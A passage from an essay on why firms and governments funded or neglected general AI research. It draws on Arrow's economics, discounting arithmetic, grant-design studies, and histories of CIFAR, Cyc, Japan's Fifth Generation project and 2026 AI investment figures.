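Arrow expected firms to neglect basic research most, because its results are mainly useful for further research, often by somebody else. Nelson had argued that a company with many product lines has the best chance of using an unexpected result. *Basic Research Spillovers, Innovation Policy and Growth*, a later model of the economy, also assumes that basic research leads to innovations in many industries and applied research only in the industry it was aimed at. This suggests that firms will also neglect general AI research, since no firm is in every business that could use the results. But that extends the argument from basic research to general research, which is a different thing.

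Arrow also tentatively identified a bias against major inventions. Suppose competing factories make a product for $10 and sell 2 million a year at that price, and every dollar off the price would sell another million. An inventor who cuts the cost to $9 can charge the factories a royalty of $1 per item. The price stays at $10, and he collects the whole benefit of $2 million a year. An inventor who cuts the cost to $1 earns most if the price falls to $6.50. He then collects $5.50 on each of 5.5 million sales, about $30 million a year, but customers gain a further $13 million that he cannot collect. If the research cost him the equivalent of $35 million a year, he would lose money on an invention worth $43 million a year to society.

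General AI would be about as major as an invention could be. But 70% of an enormous benefit is still enormous, so this bias alone would hardly deter an investor. Risk, delay and the difficulty of capturing the returns are much more serious obstacles.

Arrow concluded that governments, or others who don't have to make a profit, should pay for research. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, considered several objections to this argument and still accepted it. But Arrow also cited the view of Charles Hitch, a colleague at RAND, that government agencies, like firms, shy away from risky inventions.

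In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Hitch described how the American military changed how it chose aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Army tested them. By the early 1960s, companies competed with drawings and estimates. They tended to promise too much, and the Air Force tended to prefer those that promised most. The unrealistic specifications sometimes caused very long delays. An AI laboratory asking for a grant is in much the same position as an aircraft company that has only drawings and estimates.

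Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still agreed with most of what he had written in 1959. But he thought that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too simply, as if investors knew the odds of each outcome. In practice, the outcome is often one that nobody had imagined. The economist Manuel Trajtenberg thinks the logic of their original papers still holds after fifty years, but asks how much underinvestment there really is. The theory predicts the kinds of research that firms will neglect, but not the size of the shortfall.

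### What waiting costs

Delay makes the problem worse because investors mark down later returns by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. At a rate of 30%, plausible for a venture investor, a dollar due in *n* years is worth 1/1.3ⁿ dollars today. The table compares this with a rate of 3%, which a patient government might use.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 due in 5 years | Due in 10 years | Due in 25 years |
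|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 cents | 7.3 cents | 0.14 cents |
| 3% | 86 cents | 74 cents | 48 cents |

If a funder requires a return of 30% a year, a project that pays off in 25 years has to pay 1.3²⁰, or about 190, times as much as one that pays off in 5 years to be equally attractive. At 3% a year, it has to pay only 1.8 times as much. Two funders with different required returns could therefore disagree about whether to fund research on general AI even if they agreed on how likely it was and when it would arrive.

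Much of the 30% rate is an allowance for risk rather than impatience. Most start-ups fail, so investors need a high return from the ones that succeed. A 3% discount rate combined with a 21% risk of failure every year is equivalent to a rate of about 30%. That risk may be right for a start-up, but over 25 years it implies a 0.3% chance of success, which could be far too low for a research programme. If a programme has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding after 25 years, an investor who discounts at 3% should value each dollar of the prize at 4.8 cents, which is 34 times its value at the 30% rate. An investor who applies a rule designed for start-ups to long research may therefore reject good projects without being especially impatient.

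The same arithmetic shows how strongly impatient investors can reward forecasts of early dates. An investor who discounts at 30% a year values general AI in 10 years 51 times as much as general AI in 25 years, while one who discounts at 3% values it only 1.6 times as much.

### Missing cancer drugs

Economists find it hard to test whether impatience distorts research, because they cannot observe projects that nobody started. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams found a way to test this by studying cancer drugs.

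Before a company can sell a cancer drug in the United States, it usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly in late-stage patients, many of whom would soon die without treatment, but may take ten years or more in early-stage patients. Companies do much more research on drugs for late-stage cancer, but this doesn't prove that they dislike waiting, because early-stage drugs may be harder to invent, or patients with deadlier cancers may want new drugs more.

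Leukaemias and lymphomas help to separate these explanations. Companies testing drugs for these blood cancers can usually rely on patients' white blood cell counts instead of waiting to see how long patients live, so a trial with healthier patients need not take longer. If the length of trials had been holding back research on less deadly cancers, the less deadly blood cancers should have been an exception.

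The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more deadly and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers it improved mainly for the deadliest. Budish and colleagues attribute this difference to drugs that companies never developed, and estimate that these would have been worth tens of billions of dollars a year to American patients.

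This is strong evidence that companies avoid research with a long wait, and that the public can lose a great deal as a result, but only part of the evidence carries over to AI. Budish and colleagues name two possible causes, short-termism and the fixed length of patents. A patent's term usually starts soon after a company first makes a drug in the laboratory, so a ten-year trial uses up ten years in which the company could have sold the drug without competition. That would deter even a perfectly patient company. AI companies do not normally have to spend years on trials before they can sell anything.

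AI also has no comparison group like the blood cancers. To measure how much impatience delayed general AI, an economist would need a second group of researchers with the same computers and ideas but more patient funders.

### Grants for people and grants for projects

Universities are a better comparison for most AI research before 2010. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared American life scientists funded in one of two ways. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly pays for specific projects. Its standard grants typically last three to five years, specify the expected results in advance, and are hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, funds people instead of projects. It generally appoints them for five years, usually renews them at least once, and is lenient at the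 first review. If it doesn't renew someone, it funds them for another two years.

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Their comparison group came from 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of its funding. The researchers therefore gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and they also compared each scientist's work before and after appointment.

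The study's preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI's scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any they had written before their appointment, and they moved into newer topics. This pattern suggests that they were taking bigger risks, and would be odd if HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do well anyway.

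HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets and prestige, either of which could have brought them more citations. Azoulay and colleagues could only partly rule out these explanations, but their study is still the best evidence that funders who tolerate failure get bolder research.

ARPA funded the AI laboratories of the 1960s much as HHMI funds biologists, and Heilmeier's questions in the 1970s made DARPA more like the NIH. If AI researchers respond to incentives as biologists do, the field probably lost some of its most original work as a result. But the laboratories had about ten years of funding with little scrutiny, roughly as long as an HHMI appointment with one renewal, and they came nowhere near general AI.

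Researchers can also sometimes get round an impatient funder. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it and had good evidence within four years. When he applied to renew the grant, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. AI researchers may similarly have used applied contracts to do general research, in which case the budgets make the field look more applied than it was.

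### What AI researchers said

Several well-known AI researchers noticed their field turning away from general AI. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nils Nilsson (1995) recalled that the field's main goal had once been programs with people's general problem-solving abilities. The emphasis had then moved to what he called performance programs, which were each very good at one specialised task. Nilsson had worked on the robot Shakey and watched the change from inside one of the main laboratories. He thought the field was about to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. He was too early, but language models now use calculators, search engines and chess programs in roughly this way.

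Nilsson's account is good evidence that the change happened, but funders were not the only possible cause. In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he also discussed the field's wish to be respectable. He argued for systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a separate system for each. A young researcher who proposed this might have worried more about her colleagues' opinion than about the return on a grant, especially after forecasts like Simon's had failed.

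Raj Reddy, who led speech research at Carnegie Mellon, complained that funding agencies were afraid to support work on chess. They had some reason to be, after the questions in Congress about chess programs. But they feared looking foolish, which is different from wanting a quick return. Chess is also a weak example of neglected general research, since the methods that eventually won were narrow, and IBM paid for Deep Blue even though it had shareholders.

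Minsky, the angriest critic, said in a 2003 speech at Boston University that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", according to a *Wired* story that Spudboy100 (2003) copied to a mailing list in *MINSKY Grumbles*. He accused researchers of giving up on building a fully autonomous, thinking machine. He said the builders of expert systems had to start again with every new kind of problem because their programs never accumulated common sense. In his view, only Douglas Lenat had committed himself to the job. Lenat's Cyc project had entered more than a million rules of common sense by hand.

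Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, called these comments "surprising and disappointing". He said the previous 15 years had been very exciting, and that researchers in learning, vision, robotics and reasoning had made tremendous progress. *Wired*'s examples of what AI could do were all narrow: detecting credit-card fraud and recognising speech and faces.

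Minsky was right that few people were working directly on general AI, but later events support Russell's judgement of the research. The common sense that Minsky found lacking in machines has come, to the extent that they have it, from programs that learn from huge amounts of data, and nobody has turned Cyc's rules into general AI. Cyc also counts against the view that nobody would pay for long general projects, because a consortium of American technology companies started it in 1984 and it was still going when Minsky spoke. In the *Wired* story, Minsky blamed the researchers and did not mention their funders.

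### The investors in Prague

Investors have been open about wanting quick returns. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague, six of them discussed whether they would fund general AI. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reports that they wanted their money back, with a profit, within five to ten years at the latest.

Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe said investors pay only when they can see "the end of the tunnel", which in AI was very far away. Tak Lo, a partner at the start-up investor Zeroth.ai, liked general AI as an intellectual but less as an investor. He usually did better with companies that had a good business model or valuable data. Jakub Kotowski, who led AI at the software unit of the drug company MSD, thought the wait was too long and uncertain even for companies the size of Google and IBM.

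Like Arrow, the panellists therefore thought that governments would have to pay. None of them could say how, though some suggested that governments give the money to private managers like themselves to invest.

These investors were describing their own decisions, so they are better sources on investors' motives than Nilsson or Minsky. Their accounts fit the discounting example closely, but Gazdik also said that investors are like sheep and wait for somebody else to make the first big move. Investors have since put huge sums into companies that aim to build general AI, and they need not have become more patient to do so. An investor who discounts at 30% and comes to expect a return in 5 years instead of 25 will pay 190 times as much for the same payoff.

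The panel is therefore strong evidence that pressure for returns kept venture money out of general AI while it looked distant. None of the panellists could say whether the money would have achieved much at that stage.

### Canada's support for neural networks

The history of neural networks comes closest to answering this question. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports long-term research with public and private money, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion with most AI researchers, it started a programme on them, led by Hinton. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with him, also took part. The sums were small by DARPA's standards, but they allowed a few scattered supporters of the approach to meet regularly and exchange ideas. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an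 image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and much of the field soon took up the approach.

A funder who wanted products by 2009 would probably not have chosen neural networks. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, so in this case funding that did not require quick returns clearly supported research that mattered for general AI. Arrow had argued that nobody can tell at the start which line of research will succeed, so it is best to begin with many and drop the weaker ones as results come in. Most funders dropped neural networks too early, while CIFAR continued to support them.

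If others had been as patient, neural networks might have overtaken their rivals sooner, but probably not by decades. The winning network of 2012 learned from more than a million labelled pictures and ran on graphics chips far faster than anything available in the 1990s. Larger grants could have paid for some of the labelling, but nobody could yet make chips that fast.

Neural networks had also lost support for reasons other than impatience. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that the simplest networks could not learn certain elementary tasks, and many researchers thought this discredited the whole approach. In the 1990s and early 2000s, other learning methods often gave better results. A reviewer with no interest in quick returns could have turned Hinton down because the evidence at the time was against him.

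People remember CIFAR's programme because it worked. Japan's Fifth Generation project also had about ten years of government support, and far more money, but it did not produce the intelligent computers it had promised. Cyc was funded for even longer. Any estimate of how many years patient funding would have saved has to include those projects too.

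## The view that applied work is what advanced the field

Cyc and Japan's Fifth Generation project had the long-term funding that critics wanted for general research, yet neither produced general AI. Over the same decades, engineers working on dictation, video games and translation developed much of the technology behind today's general-purpose models. Defenders of applied research conclude that working on a specific task helps the field more than pursuing a grand aim, because researchers soon find out when an idea doesn't work. If they are right, funders who asked for applications may have brought general AI closer.

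### Recognising speech without understanding it

In the early 1970s, most speech researchers thought a machine would need to know a lot about a conversation to make out the words. They gave their programs rules of English and information about who was speaking and what they might want to say. James and Janet Baker, then graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, left all of this out. According to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, their program relied purely on statistics, such as how often two or three words appear in a row, and it soon outperformed its rivals. The Bakers' methods drew heavily on the work of engineers and statisticians outside AI.

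The Bakers used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a process that moves through a series of states, such as the individual sounds within a word. The states are hidden because the computer receives only the audio. Engineers use recordings to estimate how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a particular stretch of audio. The program then searches for the sequence of words most likely to have produced the audio.

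Suppose someone says "I ate a pear" in a noisy room, and the last word fits "bear" one and a half times as well as "pear". If "pear" follows "ate a" 50 times as often as "bear" does in the training text, the program rates "pear" as about 33 times more likely (50 divided by 1.5), without needing any information that pears are food.

This approach also avoids most of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had blamed for the failure of general methods. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible ten-word sentences. But if the chance of each word depends only on the word before it, the program has to store only the best sequence so far ending in each word. Adding another word means checking 1,000 × 1,000 pairs, so a ten-word sentence takes about 9 million checks. The assumption is false, since a word can depend on another much earlier in the sentence, but it was close enough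 to be useful.

Hidden Markov models turned out to have many other uses, including finding genes in DNA. Speech engineers also used the term "language model" for the part of their system that estimates which word comes next, and today's large language models do the same job with far more context. This is probably the best evidence for the applied view, because people who wanted a machine to take dictation were already working on the task that later produced general-purpose models.

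Paying users played a smaller part. At IBM in the late 1970s, the Bakers' program took about an hour to decode one sentence. Their company, Dragon Systems, survived its early years on custom projects, government contracts and simpler products that made the user pause between words. From 1986 DARPA paid it to work on continuous speech. The Bakers did not realise until late 1993 that desktop computers would soon be fast enough. They launched their dictation program in 1997, 22 years after finishing their doctorates, which is longer than most venture investors would have waited.

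### Tests that everyone shared

The statistical approach spread because laboratories began to evaluate their systems on the same tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives much of the credit for this to Frederick Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. They were responding to a complaint from John Pierce, the sceptic who had chaired ALPAC, that glamorous theories had misled the field about how well its machines performed.

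Under their system, every laboratory worked on the same task with the same data, and DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards held yearly evaluations. Companies and universities from Britain and France joined, and everyone quickly copied whatever had worked best. *More than Marketing?* (2024) cites the computational linguist Kenneth Church's point that frequent scores also let researchers make a small change, see whether it helped, and then try another, which they called hill climbing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's tests with shifting the field from grand claims about general AI to concrete problems, and with helping it move from hand-written rules to machine learning.

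But researchers who pursue only steady improvements in test results may settle on an approach with limited potential and miss better ones. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* concedes that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches, and reports that critics saw them as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study based on interviews with language researchers, found similar complaints. Senior researchers remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no particular results. One of them said that under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics". The interviewees were younger and had fewer competitors in the earlier period, so they may remember it as better than it was.

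*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's broader version of this criticism. If researchers must beat the top benchmark score to publish in the best venues, their safest choice is to make small improvements to a proven method. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks for the rapid decline of several rivals to neural networks after about 2014, because more computing power reliably raises the scores of neural networks but often not those of other methods.

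Neural networks had themselves been out of favour not long before, though. Shared tests helped them gain acceptance, because sceptics find it hard to dismiss a method that keeps outperforming their own. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) reports that speech researchers realised between 2009 and early 2012, before Hinton and his students won the image contest, that large neural networks could bring major advances on their standard tasks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, because there was so much stigma around them.

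Shared tests are a good way to choose among methods that already work fairly well, but a funder who relied on them alone would have dropped neural networks in the years when CIFAR kept supporting them.

### Chips for games and a network for translation

Nvidia built its early business on chips that draw pictures for video games. A game that shows 60 frames a second on a screen of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels needs about 124 million pixel colours a second, and the chip can calculate most of them independently of one another. Graphics chips therefore have many simple processors that do the same calculation on different data at once. This design also suits neural networks, because each artificial neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results without needing the others' outputs. Hinton's students trained their 2012 network in five or six days on two graphics cards that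 Nvidia sold to gamers.

An AI laboratory of the 1990s could hardly have raised the money to develop graphics chips itself, so general AI research benefited a lot from people who wanted better-looking games. But those people were not paying for AI of any kind, so although their spending helps explain when neural networks became practical, it gives little guidance on how to divide an AI research budget. Nvidia also took a long view in 2007, when it released software that let programmers use its chips for calculations other than graphics, well before many customers wanted to.

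The Transformer fits the applied view better. Its designers at Google tested it mainly on translation, and on the standard English–German test it beat the best earlier systems by more than two points on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. For each word, its central operation, called attention, calculates how relevant every word in the passage is, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the words in those proportions. For example, when the network processes "they" in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a sentence from Lenat's *CYC* (1995), it might give "police" a weight of 0.7 and share the other 0.3 among the remaining words.

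This operation works on any list of items in numerical form with a label for each item's position, so it is not limited to translation or even to language. The items can be words, patches of a picture or the building blocks of a protein. One half of the original network wrote the translation, predicting each word from the source sentence and the words it had already produced. In 2018 OpenAI trained a version of that half to predict the next word in thousands of books, and the result was its first GPT model.

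Translation gave the Transformer's designers a clear way to measure how well their idea worked, but customers had not asked for the work, and the designers wrote in their paper that they planned to try images, sound and video next. OpenAI's stated aim was already general AI when it adapted the design. The Transformer's history is therefore better evidence for using definite tasks and measured results than for applied funding. It also includes a direct attempt at general AI that got a long way using a tool developed for a narrower purpose.

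### Cyc

Douglas Lenat left Stanford in 1984 to build a computer system with common sense. He thought that a program could learn only at the edge of what it already knew, so it would need a great deal of everyday knowledge before it could learn by reading. Books leave this knowledge out because writers assume that readers have it. Writers don't explain that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table is not a table.

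Lenat planned to have people write about a million such statements in a form of logic. Most of them are true only in certain circumstances. You can't usually see another person's heart, for example, but a surgeon can. Cyc therefore stored each statement with the contexts in which it applied, and compared arguments for and against a conclusion instead of calculating exact probabilities. Lenat expected the system to begin collecting more knowledge by itself in the mid-1990s. He wrote that he had started with "little chance of success" but saw no alternative.

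Cyc had patient funders for its first ten years. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), its managers had to report to the consortium that paid for it only once or twice a year. In 1994 Cyc became an independent company, funded by contracts from government agencies and businesses. Lenat estimated in 2005 that only about half of this money moved the project in the direction it needed to go. That supports the complaint that customers distract researchers from general AI, but Cyc's progress was already slow under its original funding.

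In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 350 person-years even to approach success. By his death in 2023 it had taken more than 2,000 and produced over 25 million rules, according to the obituary on Dignity Memorial. An essay quoted in mjtsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the cost at $200 million and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. By 2016 the company was selling Cyc for jobs such as spotting possible insider dealing, and machine learning had come to dominate the field (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*).

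Lenat used the sentence about the police to argue that a machine could not use statistics to work out whom "they" referred to. Today's language models handle such sentences easily, using knowledge acquired from text. He was right that a general system would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but people did not have to enter so much of it by hand. After Lenat's death, Marcus argued in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that somebody still had to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. If Marcus was right, Cyc's aim was sound even if its method was flawed.

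### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It wanted a new type of computer that would reason from stored knowledge, and it set up a central institute, ICOT, staffed by researchers from Japanese electronics companies. ICOT relied on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, if Aiko is Ken's mother, Ken is Yuki's father, and a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can infer that Aiko is Yuki's grandmother. ICOT built special machines to draw many such inferences at once, and the largest machine had 512 processors, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

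Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Allowing for inflation, that is roughly ten times the cost of DARPA's 1970s speech programme. The machines reached the planned speed of about 150 million inferences a second. But Feigenbaum et al. found that ICOT had only demonstrated applications, not put them to use, and that the computer manufacturers had become disenchanted. In June 1992 the government offered the software to anyone who wanted it. *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, by Watkins, reproduces a *New York Times* report from that week, which argued that Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan had become a liability because the computer industry had moved in another direction.

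Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had worked with ICOT, summed up the results in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* as answers to a list of questions. He wrote that researchers could build a whole computing system on logic programming, but that it was not so much easier to use that people would switch to it. He also wrote that the special hardware ran knowledge-based programs no faster than ordinary computers did. Stevens thought these answers were worth having because a negative result in basic research is not a failure. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) went further and judged the project a success, because its main purpose had been basic research for the benefit of the international community.

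That may be a fair defence of the spending, but the project still did not bring general AI noticeably closer. It was also unusual as basic research, because its funders allowed plenty of time but much less flexibility about method. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren thought that its fixed length, milestones and hardware targets suited industrial development and had kept ICOT from changing direction. ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* says that it planned each of the three stages in detail only at the end of the one before. Both accounts could be true if ICOT was free to change the details but not its commitment to logic.

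### What the two failures prove

Cyc and the Fifth Generation both relied on people to write down knowledge in logical form, so their failures are closer to one failed idea than to two independent tests of general research. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven argued in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that in 1982 there had been no alternative to logic, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". He added that Japan's next big computing project had almost the same plan, with neural networks in place of logic. A project that had chosen neural networks in 1982 would have had a better idea, but its computers would have been far too slow to make much use of it.

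The applied successes also depended on research done with no application in mind. In 1913 the mathematician Andrei Markov counted vowels and consonants in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse to make a point about probability. Shannon used the same kind of statistics in 1948 to generate imitation English, as part of a general theory of communication. Early AI research also left useful by-products, such as Lisp. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* traces Lisp's influence in later programming languages, including Java.

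Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that products such as telephone systems that understand speech would not exist without three decades of federal support for fundamental research. He was arguing for the value of that support, so he had a reason to make this claim. Lazowska (2004), in *The IT Innovation Ecosystem*, summarised a National Research Council study of 19 parts of the computer industry, each worth at least $1 billion. Every major one had benefited from federal research, but ideas had moved back and forth between universities and companies. If that is typical, AI probably needed both basic and applied work to advance.

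The National Research Council's 1999 history, which contains *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, came to a similar view of AI. Attempts to build working devices often failed at first because they exposed unsolved problems, which then gave researchers something new to study. The Council's main lesson from speech recognition was that funders should support competing approaches, including some from outside the mainstream, because nobody could have predicted that statistical methods would work best. That lesson counts against the Fifth Generation's reliance on logic and equally against a programme in which every laboratory copies the previous year's winner. It doesn't establish how much a funder should spend on each approach.

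### What a fair test would need

A list of famous successes can make applied research look better than it is because there was more of it. Suppose that every project, applied or general, has a 3% chance of producing a method that later proves general. If funders support 100 applied projects and 5 general ones, the chance of at least one applied success is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance that all five general projects fail is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Historians would probably find several useful methods from applied work and none from general research, even though each project had the same chance of success.

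A fair test would randomly assign a large number of good proposals to be funded either as general research or as work towards an application. Both groups would need the same money, computers and freedom to change methods. The organisers would have to decide in advance what counts as a general method and record every failure. They would also have to wait a long time for the results, because neural networks would have looked disappointing in a test that ran from 1986 to 2006.

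Nobody has run such an experiment. An easier substitute would be to compare projects that only just won DARPA funding with those that only just missed it, before and after the agency began to demand military relevance. Researchers could check whether the rejected projects later succeeded with other money, or whether somebody else had the same idea years afterwards. This would work only if the agency kept its files on rejected proposals. Even complete files would leave out the ideas that researchers never submitted because they knew what DARPA wanted.

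## Investment in general-purpose models since 2010

Much of the money for AI now goes to companies that say they want to build general AI. Most of it comes from firms and investors who expect a profit, so such funders no longer avoid work on general intelligence. The newer complaint is that they fund one approach to it and very little else.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, an unusual aim for a start-up at the time. Its early backers included Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, who were rich enough to risk money on a company with no product. DeepMind raised $61.3 million from investors, according to *AGI Research*, a briefing for the data company PitchBook (Javaheri, 2024). Google bought the company in 2014, and press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million.

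Google could afford to fund DeepMind through years of losses. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, but nearly all of its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Google had enough products to make use of basic research, as Richard Nelson had argued large firms could, but it could also change what it wanted from DeepMind. DeepMind's founders spent years unsuccessfully seeking more independence. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and made Hassabis responsible for the models in its products.

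OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers pledged $1 billion, but by its own account it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a profit-seeking arm, because it expected to need billions for computing and doubted that donors would provide them. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and far more later. In 2025 OpenAI turned the arm into a more ordinary company, in which the non-profit kept formal control and about a quarter of the shares.

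Both laboratories therefore started with money from people who weren't seeking quick returns, and both came to need more than those people could provide. CIFAR's small grants had been enough to sustain interest in neural networks in the 2000s, but no charity was going to pay for training runs that cost tens and later hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, was a company from the start.

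### The sums in 2026

The largest sums are capital expenditure, or spending on buildings, chips and other equipment that lasts for years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles what the four biggest spenders have told investors to expect for 2026.

| Company | Expected in January | Expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
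| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Meta (2026) gives the same range in its third-quarter results. Alphabet's finance chief expects its spending to "increase significantly" in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

Together, the four companies spend about $2 billion a day. DARPA committed $1 billion to Strategic Computing over ten years, or a little over $3 billion in today's money, so the companies spend as much in two days. But not all of their spending is on AI, and little of it is research. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and the rest included spending on warehouses. Most of the computers will run models for customers, not train new ones.

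Anthropic's accounts are public because it filed a prospectus before listing on the stock market. The figures up to June 2026 come from Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Israel National News's *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Operating loss |
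|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | about $1.26 billion |

News coverage highlighted Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). About $72 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and as its valuation rose, the notes became worth more and counted as a larger debt.

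OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders cannot confirm its figures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter for the third-quarter figure of $10 billion, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have not counted revenue in the same way. PYMNTS relays a report that OpenAI's operating loss in the same quarter was $10.9 billion. In October, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue, the latest pace of sales extended over a year, had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of 2026. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If both reports are right, OpenAI is going to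 miss its own three-month forecast by a wide margin.

Venture investment has become concentrated in a few companies. Cummings (2026), in *$242 Billion for AI Startups. Budget Cuts for AI Researchers*, reports that four companies took $188 billion of the $300 billion invested in start-ups worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or 63%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI raised $172 billion, or 57% of the total, and the rest of the $188 billion went to Waymo, which builds self-driving cars. Much of this was not venture capital in the usual sense, since most of OpenAI's $122 billion came from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The quarter also included a record deal, so these shares may be higher than usual.

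Javaheri counts $66.5 million of venture deals in "AGI research" in 2020 and $16.6 billion in 2023. By comparison, all AI start-ups together raised about $5 billion in 2016, including those that only applied AI to advertising or health care, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017). Javaheri's category is loose and includes Databricks, which mostly sells data-management software, but the 250-fold increase is too large to be explained by loose classification.

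### Why the investors' calculation changed

Investors told a conference in 2018 that general AI was too far off to fund, and given what they knew then, they were not obviously wrong. Three things have changed since then.

**More predictable research.** In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word, a quantity called the loss. As long as the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of computing grew together, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

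loss ∝ (computing)⁻⁰·⁰⁵.

Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. A thousand times as much multiplies it by 0.71. These gains are small for the computing they require, but a company can plan around them. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. The scaling laws therefore removed part of the risk that, in Kenneth Arrow's account, makes firms neglect research. Javaheri describes founders using these laws to argue that general AI could arrive within the lifetime of a venture fund.

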